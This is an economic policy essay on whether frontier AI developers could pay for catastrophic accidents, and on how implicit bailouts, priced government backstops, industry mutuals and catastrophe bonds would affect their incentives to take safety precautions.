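In 2025 Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, roughly the most that insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they would have had to raise money from investors just after an accident.

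Trout concluded that the major developers were not plainly judgment-proof, and that other pressures, such as the race for customers, probably distorted their decisions at least as much. This surprised him, because he had earlier argued that being judgment-proof was the industry's main problem.

Anthropic is much richer now than when Trout put its revenue at about $2 billion a year. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash at the end of June. Anthropic could therefore pay Trout's $20 billion bill without borrowing, and perhaps a $100 billion one.

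But it has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Suppose a court awarded victims $200 billion, and suppliers demanded another $200 billion for canceled contracts. If the company had $131 billion left and all the claims ranked equally, each claimant would receive:

*$131 billion ÷ $400 billion ≈ 33 cents per dollar*

Victims would get about $66 billion of their $200 billion in damages. A developer that can afford a $20 billion accident can still be judgment-proof in a larger one. Trout chose $20 billion to study what insurance could change, so his conclusion doesn't settle whether developers have enough at stake to prevent the largest disasters.

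### What the victims would be left with

A developer that can pay for all the damage may not have to. According to CSIS, AI companies' contracts limit what they owe business customers, who often limit what they owe consumers in turn. People without a contract with the developer can still sue, but American courts often refuse to compensate them for purely financial losses. Fishing crews could claim lost income from BP because the Oil Pollution Act allowed it, but Congress has not passed a similar law for AI. However, Sellers reports that Anthropic has also agreed in some contracts to uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses or legal costs without a fixed limit.

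The customers' own insurance is becoming less reliable. Most older business policies don't mention AI, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover AI losses. When the wording is unclear, courts tend to side with the customer. But more than 60 insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI losses. In April, The Information, a news site, reported that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

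That figure is a share of requests rather than of policies, and an insurer with permission to exclude AI may decide not to. Even so, insurers are preparing to exclude AI earlier than they did terrorism, which they started to exclude only after September 11.

Suppose courts hold the developer responsible for half of the $100 billion. Suppose also that 100 large customers each have specialist AI insurance with a $50 million limit, and that nobody else has any cover. Their insurers would pay $5 billion in total. The table compares a developer that has as much cash as Anthropic with one that has only $10 billion. Both have as much insurance as OpenAI reportedly does.

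| | Developer with $131 billion | Developer with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's insurance** | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| **Developer's own money** | $49.7 billion | $10 billion |
| **Customers' insurance** | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| **Left for victims or the government** | $45 billion | $84.7 billion |

Even with the richer developer, victims bear almost half of the loss. The exact split depends on my assumptions about the courts and the customers, but under any of those assumptions the developer's insurance would cover a negligible share.

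The money would also not arrive in the order the table lists it. Courts might take years to decide what the developer owed, while a small shop might run out of cash in weeks. The government would therefore have to decide on relief while almost all of the $100 billion was still unpaid. It could pay victims quickly and take over their claims against the developer, much as federal agencies billed BP for fighting the oil spill. If the developer could pay, taxpayers would get some of their money back. CSIS wants Congress to prepare an explicit backstop for such losses, but none exists yet.

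### Is the harm large enough?

The shortfall in victims' compensation explains why a government might pay somebody, but developers would become careless only if they expected the government to help them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that this expectation requires at least two things. The possible harm must be large enough to force an emergency response, and people must see the AI industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would rescue it.

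Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out disasters such as a biological attack planned with AI, or AI agents that shut down critical infrastructure. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 came close to that. But the British government arranged an emergency guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack that cost about £1.9 billion, so much less harm than in Trout's examples may be enough to prompt a rescue. Anthropic wrote in its filing that hackers had already used AI to find weaknesses and write malicious software in high-profile attacks.

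The first condition is therefore easy to accept if it concerns what could happen. It is less informative about who would get the money, since the government might lend only to shops after card payments fail.

### Is the industry too important to lose?

The second condition is harder to judge, because a company can matter to investors without anyone needing its products every day. AI matters to investors. AI-related companies accounted for as much as 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between October 2022 and October 2026, according to a resolution proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). One AI company's market value is about 16% of US GDP, according to the same resolution. In 2008, mortgage losses spread through banks that had borrowed heavily, and some AI companies now borrow heavily too.

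The economy's day-to-day dependence on any one developer is less clear. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court over that.

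Then in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The government probably wouldn't have done this if it thought the economy could not function without those models.

But customers could still use Anthropic's other models or switch to a competitor, so the episode shows little about what would happen if all the leading models became unavailable. Trout's condition is about the whole industry, which is much harder to replace than any one company. In November 2025, David Sacks likewise argued that a developer could be allowed to fail because others would take its place.

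This creates a different moral hazard. If the government would let one developer fail but would rescue several that failed together, each has less reason to avoid a risk that all the others are taking. A developer that skips a test its competitors also skip is more likely to fail at the same time as they do. Economists who study banks call this problem "too many to fail". US airlines benefited from being in trouble together in 2020.

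The second condition seems partly met. Investors have some reason to expect the government to support the industry in a crisis, but a developer that had just caused a disaster on its own could not count on that support.

### Punishment and rescue together

A disaster could also turn the government against the whole industry. Trout compares AI to nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, public anger and tougher regulation damaged the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. A developer that expected similar treatment would have a strong reason to be careful and, Trout argues, less hope of a bailout.

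In 2012 the Japanese government put ¥1 trillion into Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plant, and took control of the company so that it could keep supplying electricity and compensating victims. Shareholders lost most of their money, but bondholders did not. If a government rescued an AI developer in the same way, the developer's lenders would have less reason than its owners to care about safety.

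Punishment may also deter a developer less than its total cost suggests, because innocent competitors bear much of that cost. Suppose a disaster leads the government to ban new models for a year, costing each of five developers $50 billion. A developer deciding whether to pay for a precaution has a financial reason to count its own $50 billion loss, but not the $200 billion its competitors would lose.

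American nuclear companies understood this problem after Three Mile Island and created an institute that inspects every plant. Its findings now affect what each company pays for insurance. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could become something similar but has a very long way to go.

Federal and state authorities have already acted against AI developers without a catastrophe. Besides its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic disclosed a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, and a group of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI in June 2026. In August, a federal judge ruled that the government's actions against Anthropic over military uses were retaliation for its views, but an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September.

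If relations like these affect who gets rescued, an ad hoc rescue would reward a developer for its political connections in Washington, whether or not it tested its models well.

### Promises about a different disaster

Politicians have repeatedly promised not to bail out AI companies, but nearly all of these promises are about failed investments. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made a remark about a "backstop" that she soon took back. Her remark and the denials from Sacks and Sam Altman that followed were also about failed investments. Altman still accepted the government as insurer of last resort for catastrophes.

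The House resolution, which 13 Democrats introduced in October 2026, is also about investments. It asks Congress to refuse money and "exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing insolvency because of "acute stress within the artificial intelligence market", and instead to help the Americans who are harmed. Its sponsors were worried about a bubble, as they explained in the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The resolution is nonbinding, and failing companies would go through bankruptcy, according to Luckey's *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (2026).

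The wording could still apply to some rescues after a catastrophe. If investors abandoned the whole industry after one developer's accident, competitors that ran out of money would be suffering from stress in the AI market, and the resolution would oppose rescuing them. Whether it would cover the developer at fault is less clear, since that company might be insolvent because of its victims' claims.

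Manríquez (2026) reports in *‘Let Them Fail’* that Democrats won control of the House days after the resolution appeared, and that Maxine Waters, who co-led the resolution, is likely to chair the committee that oversees banks. Some conservatives agree with the sponsors. Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to oppose AI bailouts too in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*.

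Opposition from both parties did not stop a rescue in 2008. On September 29, the House rejected the $700 billion bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House approved a revised version.

In the November 2026 article *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California promises that there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout if the technology sector collapses. He recalls that Democrats and Republicans approved the 2008 rescue reluctantly, in the middle of the crisis. He means this as a warning, but it is also a good reason to doubt that a future Congress would keep his promise.

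Schiff's article is also mainly about debt and failed investments, but he mentions in one clause that AI companies may have to pay for harm their AI agents cause. He wants investors to understand that others won't bear this risk for them. That is the closest any of these politicians comes to refusing a bailout after a catastrophe. A refusal could protect taxpayers, but if the damage exceeded what the company owned, victims would bear the remaining loss.

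Others have discussed the government owning part of the AI industry. The August 2026 proposal to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic, published by Schneier on Security, would apply if investors rejected them, so it too concerned failed investments. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's filing, alongside the fight with the Pentagon. A recent precedent is the stake of about 10% that the US government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. That was industrial policy, unrelated to any catastrophe.

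A government stake in an AI developer could change what happens after a disaster, depending on when the government acquires it. The government took almost 80% of AIG in exchange for rescuing it, which punished the existing shareholders. If the government already owned 10% of a $1 trillion developer, it would lose up to $100 billion by letting the company fail, so investors would have more reason to expect a rescue. But an owner can also ask to see safety tests before a disaster.

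### Has anyone become less careful?

There appears to be no public evidence that an AI developer has taken less care because it expected a rescue. Trout explains why it could happen but gives no example. Schiff writes only that investors "may be" counting on a bailout, and he means a bailout of bad investments.

One of Trout's own arguments suggests the effect could be small. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash for accidents. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently. Trout uses this to argue that being judgment-proof is not the main problem. But an executive who wouldn't become more careful with an extra $80 billion at stake probably wouldn't become much less careful if the government might cover $80 billion. This is only an intuition about two people, and their lenders and insurers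 might react more strongly.

The evidence that competition affects safety decisions is more direct, because developers describe it themselves. Anthropic told investors that it might delay or withhold a model if tests raised concerns, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

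Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI. So the possibility of a rescue has not prevented every costly precaution. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have acted sooner or done more if it had been certain that the government would not rescue it.

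If Anthropic's shares start trading and it also sells bonds, economists could use the prices of both to estimate how likely investors think a rescue is, as Berndt and colleagues did for giant banks. That would be better evidence than we have now, but it wouldn't show how long engineers spend on testing.

To learn whether expecting a bailout makes AI developers less careful, researchers would need something like the German savings bank reform, which ended a guarantee for some companies and not for others. They could then check whether the affected developers started to test their models for longer. One finance chief's remark, soon withdrawn, changes expectations too little for such a comparison.

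### A loss that nobody can repay

Some AI researchers and executives fear a disaster that kills everyone. Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. No government can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. Neither the expectation of a rescue nor the threat of lawsuits therefore changes how much a developer would lose from extinction.

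It could still raise the risk indirectly. Trout expects that measures against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two have the same causes. Consider again the developer that skipped $3 billion of precautions because it saw a 50% chance of a rescue. If those precautions would also have removed a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the average number of deaths they would have prevented is:

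*8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000*

The developer would not count any of those deaths, whether or not it expected a rescue. But if it had not expected one, it would still have paid for the precautions to avoid the $40 billion loss.

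## Whether a priced backstop would leave developers more careful

A developer may skip precautions because it hopes the government will rescue it for free. Congress could replace that hope with an explicit backstop that charges a risk-based fee and includes a retention, the part of any loss the developer must cover itself. Guaranteed protection would give the developer less reason to take care, but the fee and the retention would give it more. Whether it would be more careful overall depends mostly on how closely the fee follows its own risk.

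### How good does the fee have to be?

A small model can illustrate this with numbers. Its figures are invented, and the model does not come from a published study.

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in assets and could cause a disaster that costs $100 billion. The government has promised nothing, but the developer sees a 50% chance of a rescue that would cover 80% of its own loss. On average, a disaster would cost the developer:

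*$40 billion × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = $24 billion*

This is the developer's exposure. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of disaster by one percentage point saves the developer 1% of its exposure, or $240 million a year, while saving everyone together $1 billion a year.

Now suppose an explicit backstop pays everything above a retention of $10 billion, and the developer pays a yearly fee. With a perfect fee, the same precaution would lower the fee by 1% of the government's $90 billion share, or $900 million. Real fees would respond less. If *f* is the fraction of a change in the developer's true risk that shows up in its fee, its exposure is:

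*$10 billion + f × $90 billion*

The developer's exposure is more than the $24 billion it faced with no promise only if *f* is above about 16%. With a flat fee, *f* is zero and the exposure is $10 billion, so the developer has less than half as much reason to take care as it had with no promise.

The size of the fee matters much less than how it changes with the developer's precautions. Trout describes this as the difference between the level of an insurance premium and its slope. A fee that ranges from $100 million to $300 million depending on precautions gives a developer more reason to be careful than a flat fee of $1 billion, even though the government collects far less.

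The threshold also depends on what the developer would expect without the backstop:

| Expectation without a backstop | Exposure | The explicit backstop does better if |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | $40 billion | *f* is above 33% |
| 50% chance of a rescue covering 80% | $24 billion | *f* is above 16% |
| Certain rescue covering 80% | $8 billion | always, even with a flat fee |
| Certain rescue covering everything | $0 | always, with any retention |

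An explicit backstop therefore helps most where everybody already expects a rescue, and can easily make things worse where nobody does. When the government rescued Fannie Mae and AIG, shareholders lost most of their investment, so a rescue of that kind covers little of the owners' loss. For owners, the first row may be more accurate even if a rescue is likely.

The threshold also depends on the size of the disaster. If the disaster cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the threshold would fall from 16% to 1.4%, because a developer with $40 billion would otherwise ignore almost all of the damage. Even a crude fee would then be an improvement. But a developer with $100 billion that expected no rescue would already face the whole cost of a $100 billion disaster, and an explicit backstop would need a perfect fee to give it the same incentive.

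A priced backstop could also do better than an implicit one and still leave developers too careless. If the precaution costs $500 million a year, it is worth taking because it saves $1 billion. Yet the developer would skip it both with no promise and with a fee just above the 16% threshold. It would pay for the precaution only if *f* were above 44%.

All of this assumes that developers take more care as their exposure rises. Trout suspects that they stop increasing their safety efforts once the possible damages are large enough. In that case, both the fee and the difference between $10 billion and $24 billion might hardly matter.

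### If the government rescues the retention too

The model assumes the government will make the developer pay its $10 billion. Clarke and Wren-Lewis doubted that a benefactor could stick to such a limit, and the government would have good reason to waive the payment if hospitals depended on the developer.

If the developer sees the same 50% chance that the government will cover 80% of its retention, its exposure from the retention drops to $6 billion, and the fee must follow at least 20% of its risk instead of 16%. If the developer is certain that the government will pay the whole retention, the fee must follow at least 27% of its risk.

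Fees are more reliable than retentions because the developer has already paid them when disaster strikes. A government can still waive fees, though, as the Treasury repeatedly did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

A larger retention would make the quality of the fee less important. Suppose the government paid victims at once and then collected from the developer until it had nothing left, so that the retention was the full $40 billion. With the usual chance of being let off, the developer's exposure would be:

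*$40 billion × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) + f × $60 billion = $24 billion + f × $60 billion*

If a developer must cover losses up to everything it owns before the backstop pays, it has at least as much to lose as it would if the government promised nothing, even if the backstop's fee is flat. This holds only if the written backstop doesn't make a rescue of the developer itself more likely. Such a large retention (the share of losses the developer must cover first) would also leave investors unprotected, so developers would probably lobby for a smaller one.

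### A fee set by survey

Someone still has to estimate each developer's risk, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed using a survey. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee for each training run in exchange for an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's liability. Participation would be compulsory so that the most careful developers couldn't opt out and leave the government covering only the less careful ones.

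A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would regularly ask experts inside and outside the industry, including the developers, how likely those disasters are. Developers know the most about their own models, but they have the strongest reason to understate the danger.

Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of paying experts for opinions that nobody can check. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Suppose 40% say that a kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the experts had predicted on average that only 25% would say so. The experts who gave that answer earn more because it was more common than predicted.

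This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who is worried about a model will expect more colleagues to be worried than an unworried expert does. The worried expert should therefore expect "worried" to be a surprisingly common answer, and earns the most on average by answering truthfully.

The method works only if most of the other respondents are also honest. A developer could also save far more on its fee by lying than it would earn from the survey. Trout suggests paying much more for the survey, or excluding a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's own fee. Under the second rule, a developer's answers would affect only its competitors' fees, so it might exaggerate the risks instead. Trout would therefore have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents and fine collusion heavily.

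The survey method pays experts for reporting what they believe, but experts who answer honestly can still be wrong. Because these disasters are so rare, it might take decades to find out whether they were right.

A more basic problem is that the fee might not depend on how careful a developer is. Trout recommends tying it to effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. In the sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. A developer that spent six more months testing such a model would be safer but might pay the same fee. Trout also mentions individualized fees, and a survey could ask about particular developers, but experts outside the company would know much less about individual developers.

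The proposal does have an advantage that no retention or lawsuit can offer. Since developers pay in advance, the fee can charge them even for a risk of human extinction, after which nobody could collect damages. The charge would be enormous, however. The precautions in the earlier example removed a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which is 800,000 deaths on average. At $10 million per life, somewhat less than US agencies typically use, a perfect fee for leaving that risk in place would be:

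*800,000 × $10 million = $8 trillion*

Even 1% of that is $80 billion. The government would have to leave nearly all the risk out of the fee or accept that the fee would stop the training run.

Trout would spend the revenue partly on safety research, with a matching formula that favors projects many developers support. Under the standard version of that formula, a project to which one developer gives $100 million gets no public money. If four developers give $25 million each, the total becomes:

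*(√25 + √25 + √25 + √25)² = 400*

The project would receive $400 million, of which $300 million is public money. Returning money to the industry this way doesn't weaken the fee's incentive to be careful, because a developer can't get more money back by taking more risk.

### Private money first

Two proposals from 2026 rely less on the government's ability to set a good fee. CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* both propose that each developer's own cover pay first, then a pool funded by the whole industry, and then the government.

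*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the government is already exposed to these losses, so it may as well demand better security, more transparency and a premium in exchange for a backstop. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, such as how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. No private evaluator could produce those scores, and insurers could use them to match prices more closely to risk.

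CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but wait to set its terms until there is a public record of AI incidents, because without loss data the backstop would be designed "in the dark". The advice is sensible for frequent, small losses. But records of wrong medical codes and mistaken refunds will be of little use in estimating how often a model might crash a payment system, so Congress could wait a long time for useful data on the largest risks.

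The US government already has insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. This would be quicker than waiting for a real disaster, but it would mainly help estimate the size of the loss, and setting a risk-based fee also requires knowing the probability.

CSIS adds that if private insurers turn out to cover AI well, the backstop would never pay out and "thus would cost nothing". But as with the 2008 rescues, the protection would be worth something to investors even if the government never paid.

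CSIS mentions roughly $500 million in private retention, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and credits these figures to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That paper uses the $500 million figure in its text for nuclear insurance, and the proportions in its AI diagram are only illustrative. CSIS says the exact figures matter less than having private money pay first.

For a developer's incentives, the figures matter a great deal. Suppose the developer pays the first $500 million, and five developers share the next $20 billion equally. In a $100 billion disaster, the one at fault pays $4.5 billion. The government covers the remaining $79.5 billion, so to match the $24 billion exposure without a promise, its fee would have to follow:

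*($24 billion − $4.5 billion) ÷ $79.5 billion ≈ 25%*

With a flat fee, the developer's exposure would fall by about four fifths. But the other four developers could each lose $4 billion through the pool, so they would have a reason to object to a reckless competitor if they could find out what it was doing.

Both proposals also come from people with a stake in the outcome. One has a lead author who works for a company that sells AI insurance. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private inspectors for AI, sponsored the other, which recommends using them. Inspectors who could tell a careful developer from a careless one would still make a risk-based fee possible. Connecticut plans to license up to five inspectors in a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027.

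### How fees become flat

Governments have a poor record of charging for risk. The terrorism program charges nothing in advance, and Congress reversed many of its increases in flood premiums. The federal indemnity for nuclear plants charged each plant a fixed rate for its maximum power, which didn't reward precautions taken after the design stage. The government eventually phased it out in favor of pooling by the industry. The federal fund for oil spills relies mainly on a tax per barrel, which is the same for careful and careless companies. Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance for limiting moral hazard.

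Bank deposit insurance should have been easier to price than an AI backstop, since regulators can inspect a bank's loans and have seen thousands of banks fail. Yet the US government charged every bank the same rate from the 1930s until 1993. From 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing because the insurance fund had reached its target. A VoxEU column on a proposed European scheme warns that premiums below the insurance's fair cost distort what banks do.

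This happens partly because a fee that singles out one company gives it a strong reason to lobby, while the taxpayers who lose from a flat fee barely notice. Officials who expect a court challenge will also prefer to base the fee on something they can measure, such as barrels or megawatts. For AI, the obvious choice is computing power.

Trout argues that a crude price is still useful because it can discourage activity (how many models a developer trains and how widely it sells them), even though it may not reward care (the precautions the developer takes with each model). Similarly, a tax on miles driven reduces driving even though it doesn't make anyone drive more carefully. If competition pushes developers to release too much too soon, a fee based on computing power could reduce the risk even if nobody knows whose tests are best.

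A government can also attach conditions to its cover. When insurers can't judge how secure a company is, they often refuse to sell it a cyber policy unless its staff use a second form of identification to log in. A backstop with a flat fee could similarly require developers to run certain tests before releasing an AI system. The model with *f* leaves this out, so it understates how careful developers would be under a flat fee with good conditions. But these conditions amount to safety regulation, and a government could impose them without offering a backstop.

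Explicit cover can also increase activity by making AI safer to invest in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counts it as a success that a federal backstop gave electric companies the confidence to build nuclear plants. Suppose a backstop makes each new AI model 20% less likely to cause a disaster but leads developers to release 50% more of them. The total risk becomes:

*0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2*

Each model is safer, but disasters are 20% more likely overall. A high enough fee on each training run would prevent that increase, and the developers' investors would then have less reason to want the backstop.

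### Nobody wants to fail first

An explicit backstop also removes doubt about whether the government will pay. Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, show how such doubt could restrain banks even when the government can't commit to refusing a rescue.

In their model, a bank runs into trouble, and the government can't tell why. If the trouble is limited to that bank, a healthy competitor can take it over and no rescue is necessary. If every bank has the same problem, only the government can help. A fairly optimistic government lets the first bank fail and waits to see whether a second gets into trouble.

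No bank wants to be the first to fail, so each tries to be slightly safer than the others, until none of them is taking excessive risk. In the simplest version of the model, banks end up exactly as careful as they would be if the government could commit to refusing bailouts. If luck also affects which bank fails first, they end up somewhere between that and the careless outcome.

In this case the government itself is unsure whether it would step in. Officials would not get the same effect if they had already decided on a rescue and were deliberately vague about it.

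A similar doubt could easily arise after an AI accident. Ministers would want to know whether the fault lay in one model or in all of them, and the first developer might go bankrupt while they waited to find out. If that possibility led the developer to put its chance of rescue at 20% instead of 50%, its exposure with no promise of rescue would rise from $24 billion to $33.6 billion. An explicit backstop would then need a fee that tracked 26% of the developer's risk to make it more careful than it would be with no promise.

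But the model does not fit AI very well. Nosal and Ordoñez find that restraint is stronger when there are many banks, because a healthy buyer is easier to find and the government learns more by waiting, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. Restraint also breaks down if one bank is much larger than the rest. The government has to save that bank even if it fails first, so it takes excessive risks, and the smaller banks need only be a little safer than it is.

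Waiting must also be possible, which it would not be if the failure had stopped card payments. Any benefit from doubt comes partly at the expense of the victims, who have to wait too.

An explicit backstop needs clear terms. CSIS wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. It points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers until January 2024 over $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack, because its policies excluded acts of war. A clear definition would get money to victims sooner, but developers would also know exactly when they could count on the government.

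### When countries began insuring deposits

Many countries have switched from an implicit to an explicit backstop for bank deposits, though none has done so for AI. Until the early 1990s, most countries had no explicit deposit insurance, but governments commonly helped depositors when a bank failed. Economists have since studied whether banks took more or less risk after the backstop became explicit.

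In the European Union, explicit deposit insurance seems to have led banks to take less risk. Gropp and Vesala (2001), in *Deposit insurance and moral hazard*, compared banks in countries with and without it, and before and after governments introduced it, and found that it significantly reduced risk-taking. They think this is because people had previously expected governments to protect nearly everyone who lent to a bank. A law that protected only depositors implied that other lenders might lose money, which gave those lenders a reason to watch the bank.

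The largest banks did not change their behavior, probably because lenders still expected governments to save them. In a later version, *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring*, Gropp and Vesala found that the benefit was limited to smaller banks that had little future profit to lose and owed a lot to lenders who would be repaid only after depositors. Banks also came to rely more on insured deposits, so a smaller share of their lenders had reason to monitor them.

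Other studies found more risk. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and concluded in 2002 that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where the cover was generous and legal and regulatory institutions were weak. In 2010 Ioannidou and Penas published a study of Bolivia, which introduced deposit insurance in 2001. Using the banks' own loan ratings, they found that banks made riskier loans afterwards and that those loans also performed worse.

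Much of this disagreement probably comes from what people expected before governments introduced insurance. If Europeans had been almost certain of a rescue, European banks started near the bottom of the earlier table, where any credible limit on protection helps. Where lenders had expected to lose money, banks started near the top, and insurance without a good risk-based price made them less careful. The quality of supervision also differs between countries. Some governments introduce insurance because their banks are already in trouble, so comparisons across countries could make insurance look more harmful than it is.

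The European result is less likely for AI. Nobody has shown that AI developers or their lenders are nearly certain of a rescue after a catastrophe, and the biggest developers resemble the large banks that didn't respond. According to *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, a review of the research, the main benefit of deposit insurance is preventing panics in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. That benefit may not carry over to AI, because insurance against AI accidents would compensate victims but do much less to prevent the disaster itself.

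The European result also depended on leaving some lenders unprotected, which is harder to do for AI. Suppose the government pays $90 billion of the victims' claims and the developer pays $10 billion. The developer still has $30 billion, so its lenders probably lose nothing, even though they aren't mentioned in the law. To keep lenders at risk, the government would have to pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the developer, as with the $40 billion retention.

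These studies compare countries and periods with and without explicit insurance. They don't test whether a risk-based fee works better than a flat one, so they can't show whether the 16% in the model is even roughly right.

### Developers that insure each other

Developers could also insure each other without public money by forming a *mutual*, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout finds that nearly all of the best-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involved mutuals. Members can judge each other's work, and they have reason to charge a careless member more because their own money is at stake. Engineers from AI companies could work at the mutual for a time, as nuclear engineers have done in similar programs.

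Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual would also enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Lawsuits do little of this, because most end in a settlement that lawyers write rather than in an expert investigation. All three work for an AI insurer, so they may overestimate what insurance can do.

In the model, a mutual looks better than a backstop with a small retention. Suppose the developer's four competitors agree to put up $30 billion between them if it causes a disaster. The victims of a $100 billion disaster would then receive $70 billion instead of $40 billion. The developer would still lose everything it owned unless the government rescued it, so the cover would not make it less careful about a disaster that large. If its dues followed its risk, they would make it more careful:

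*$24 billion + f × $30 billion*

The moral hazard would come from smaller accidents. A developer that causes $20 billion of damage can pay for it and, like BP, would probably have to. If the mutual covered everything above the first $10 billion, the developer would lose only half as much, apart from higher dues. Accurate dues would therefore matter most for accidents that members could have paid for themselves.

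Developers are unlikely to form a mutual insurer for catastrophes without pressure. Trout would require a few frontier AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes and forbid them to buy it from their own captive insurers. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, but expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. If the developers didn't form a mutual, the government could force ordinary insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

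Even at a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 1% of what Anthropic took in during a single quarter of 2026. That cover would pay for only 2% of a $100 billion disaster, so its main value would be in creating an organization to inspect developers. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading AI companies are already setting up a national structure to govern themselves. But they would find it much harder to agree to pay for a competitor's accident than to agree on rules.

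A more ambitious proposal in Lawfare would make developers jointly liable for whatever the one at fault couldn't pay. In the model, that shortfall is $60 billion, or $15 billion for each of the other four. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers would then want to share safety tools with competitors, since a competitor's accident could ruin them too. Victims might receive full compensation without help from taxpayers. But a disaster could drive investors out of the whole industry just as the other four had to raise $60 billion.

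Some of the money could come from outside the industry. Investors in a *catastrophe bond* put money in a trust and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover extreme AI risks and push developers toward stricter safety standards. The interest rate would also give a public estimate of the risk, which might help set a fee. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is skeptical of the bonds, because investors know much less than developers and would still need someone to assess the models. The bonds are also expensive, and in cyber insurance they provide only about 0.5% of the cover.

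None of these private arrangements stops a government from paying more after the disaster. If losses exceeded the mutual's $30 billion, victims would ask Congress for the rest. And if all five developers' models had the same flaw, the members would owe each other money that none of them could pay. The government would then have to decide whether to rescue the mutual as well.
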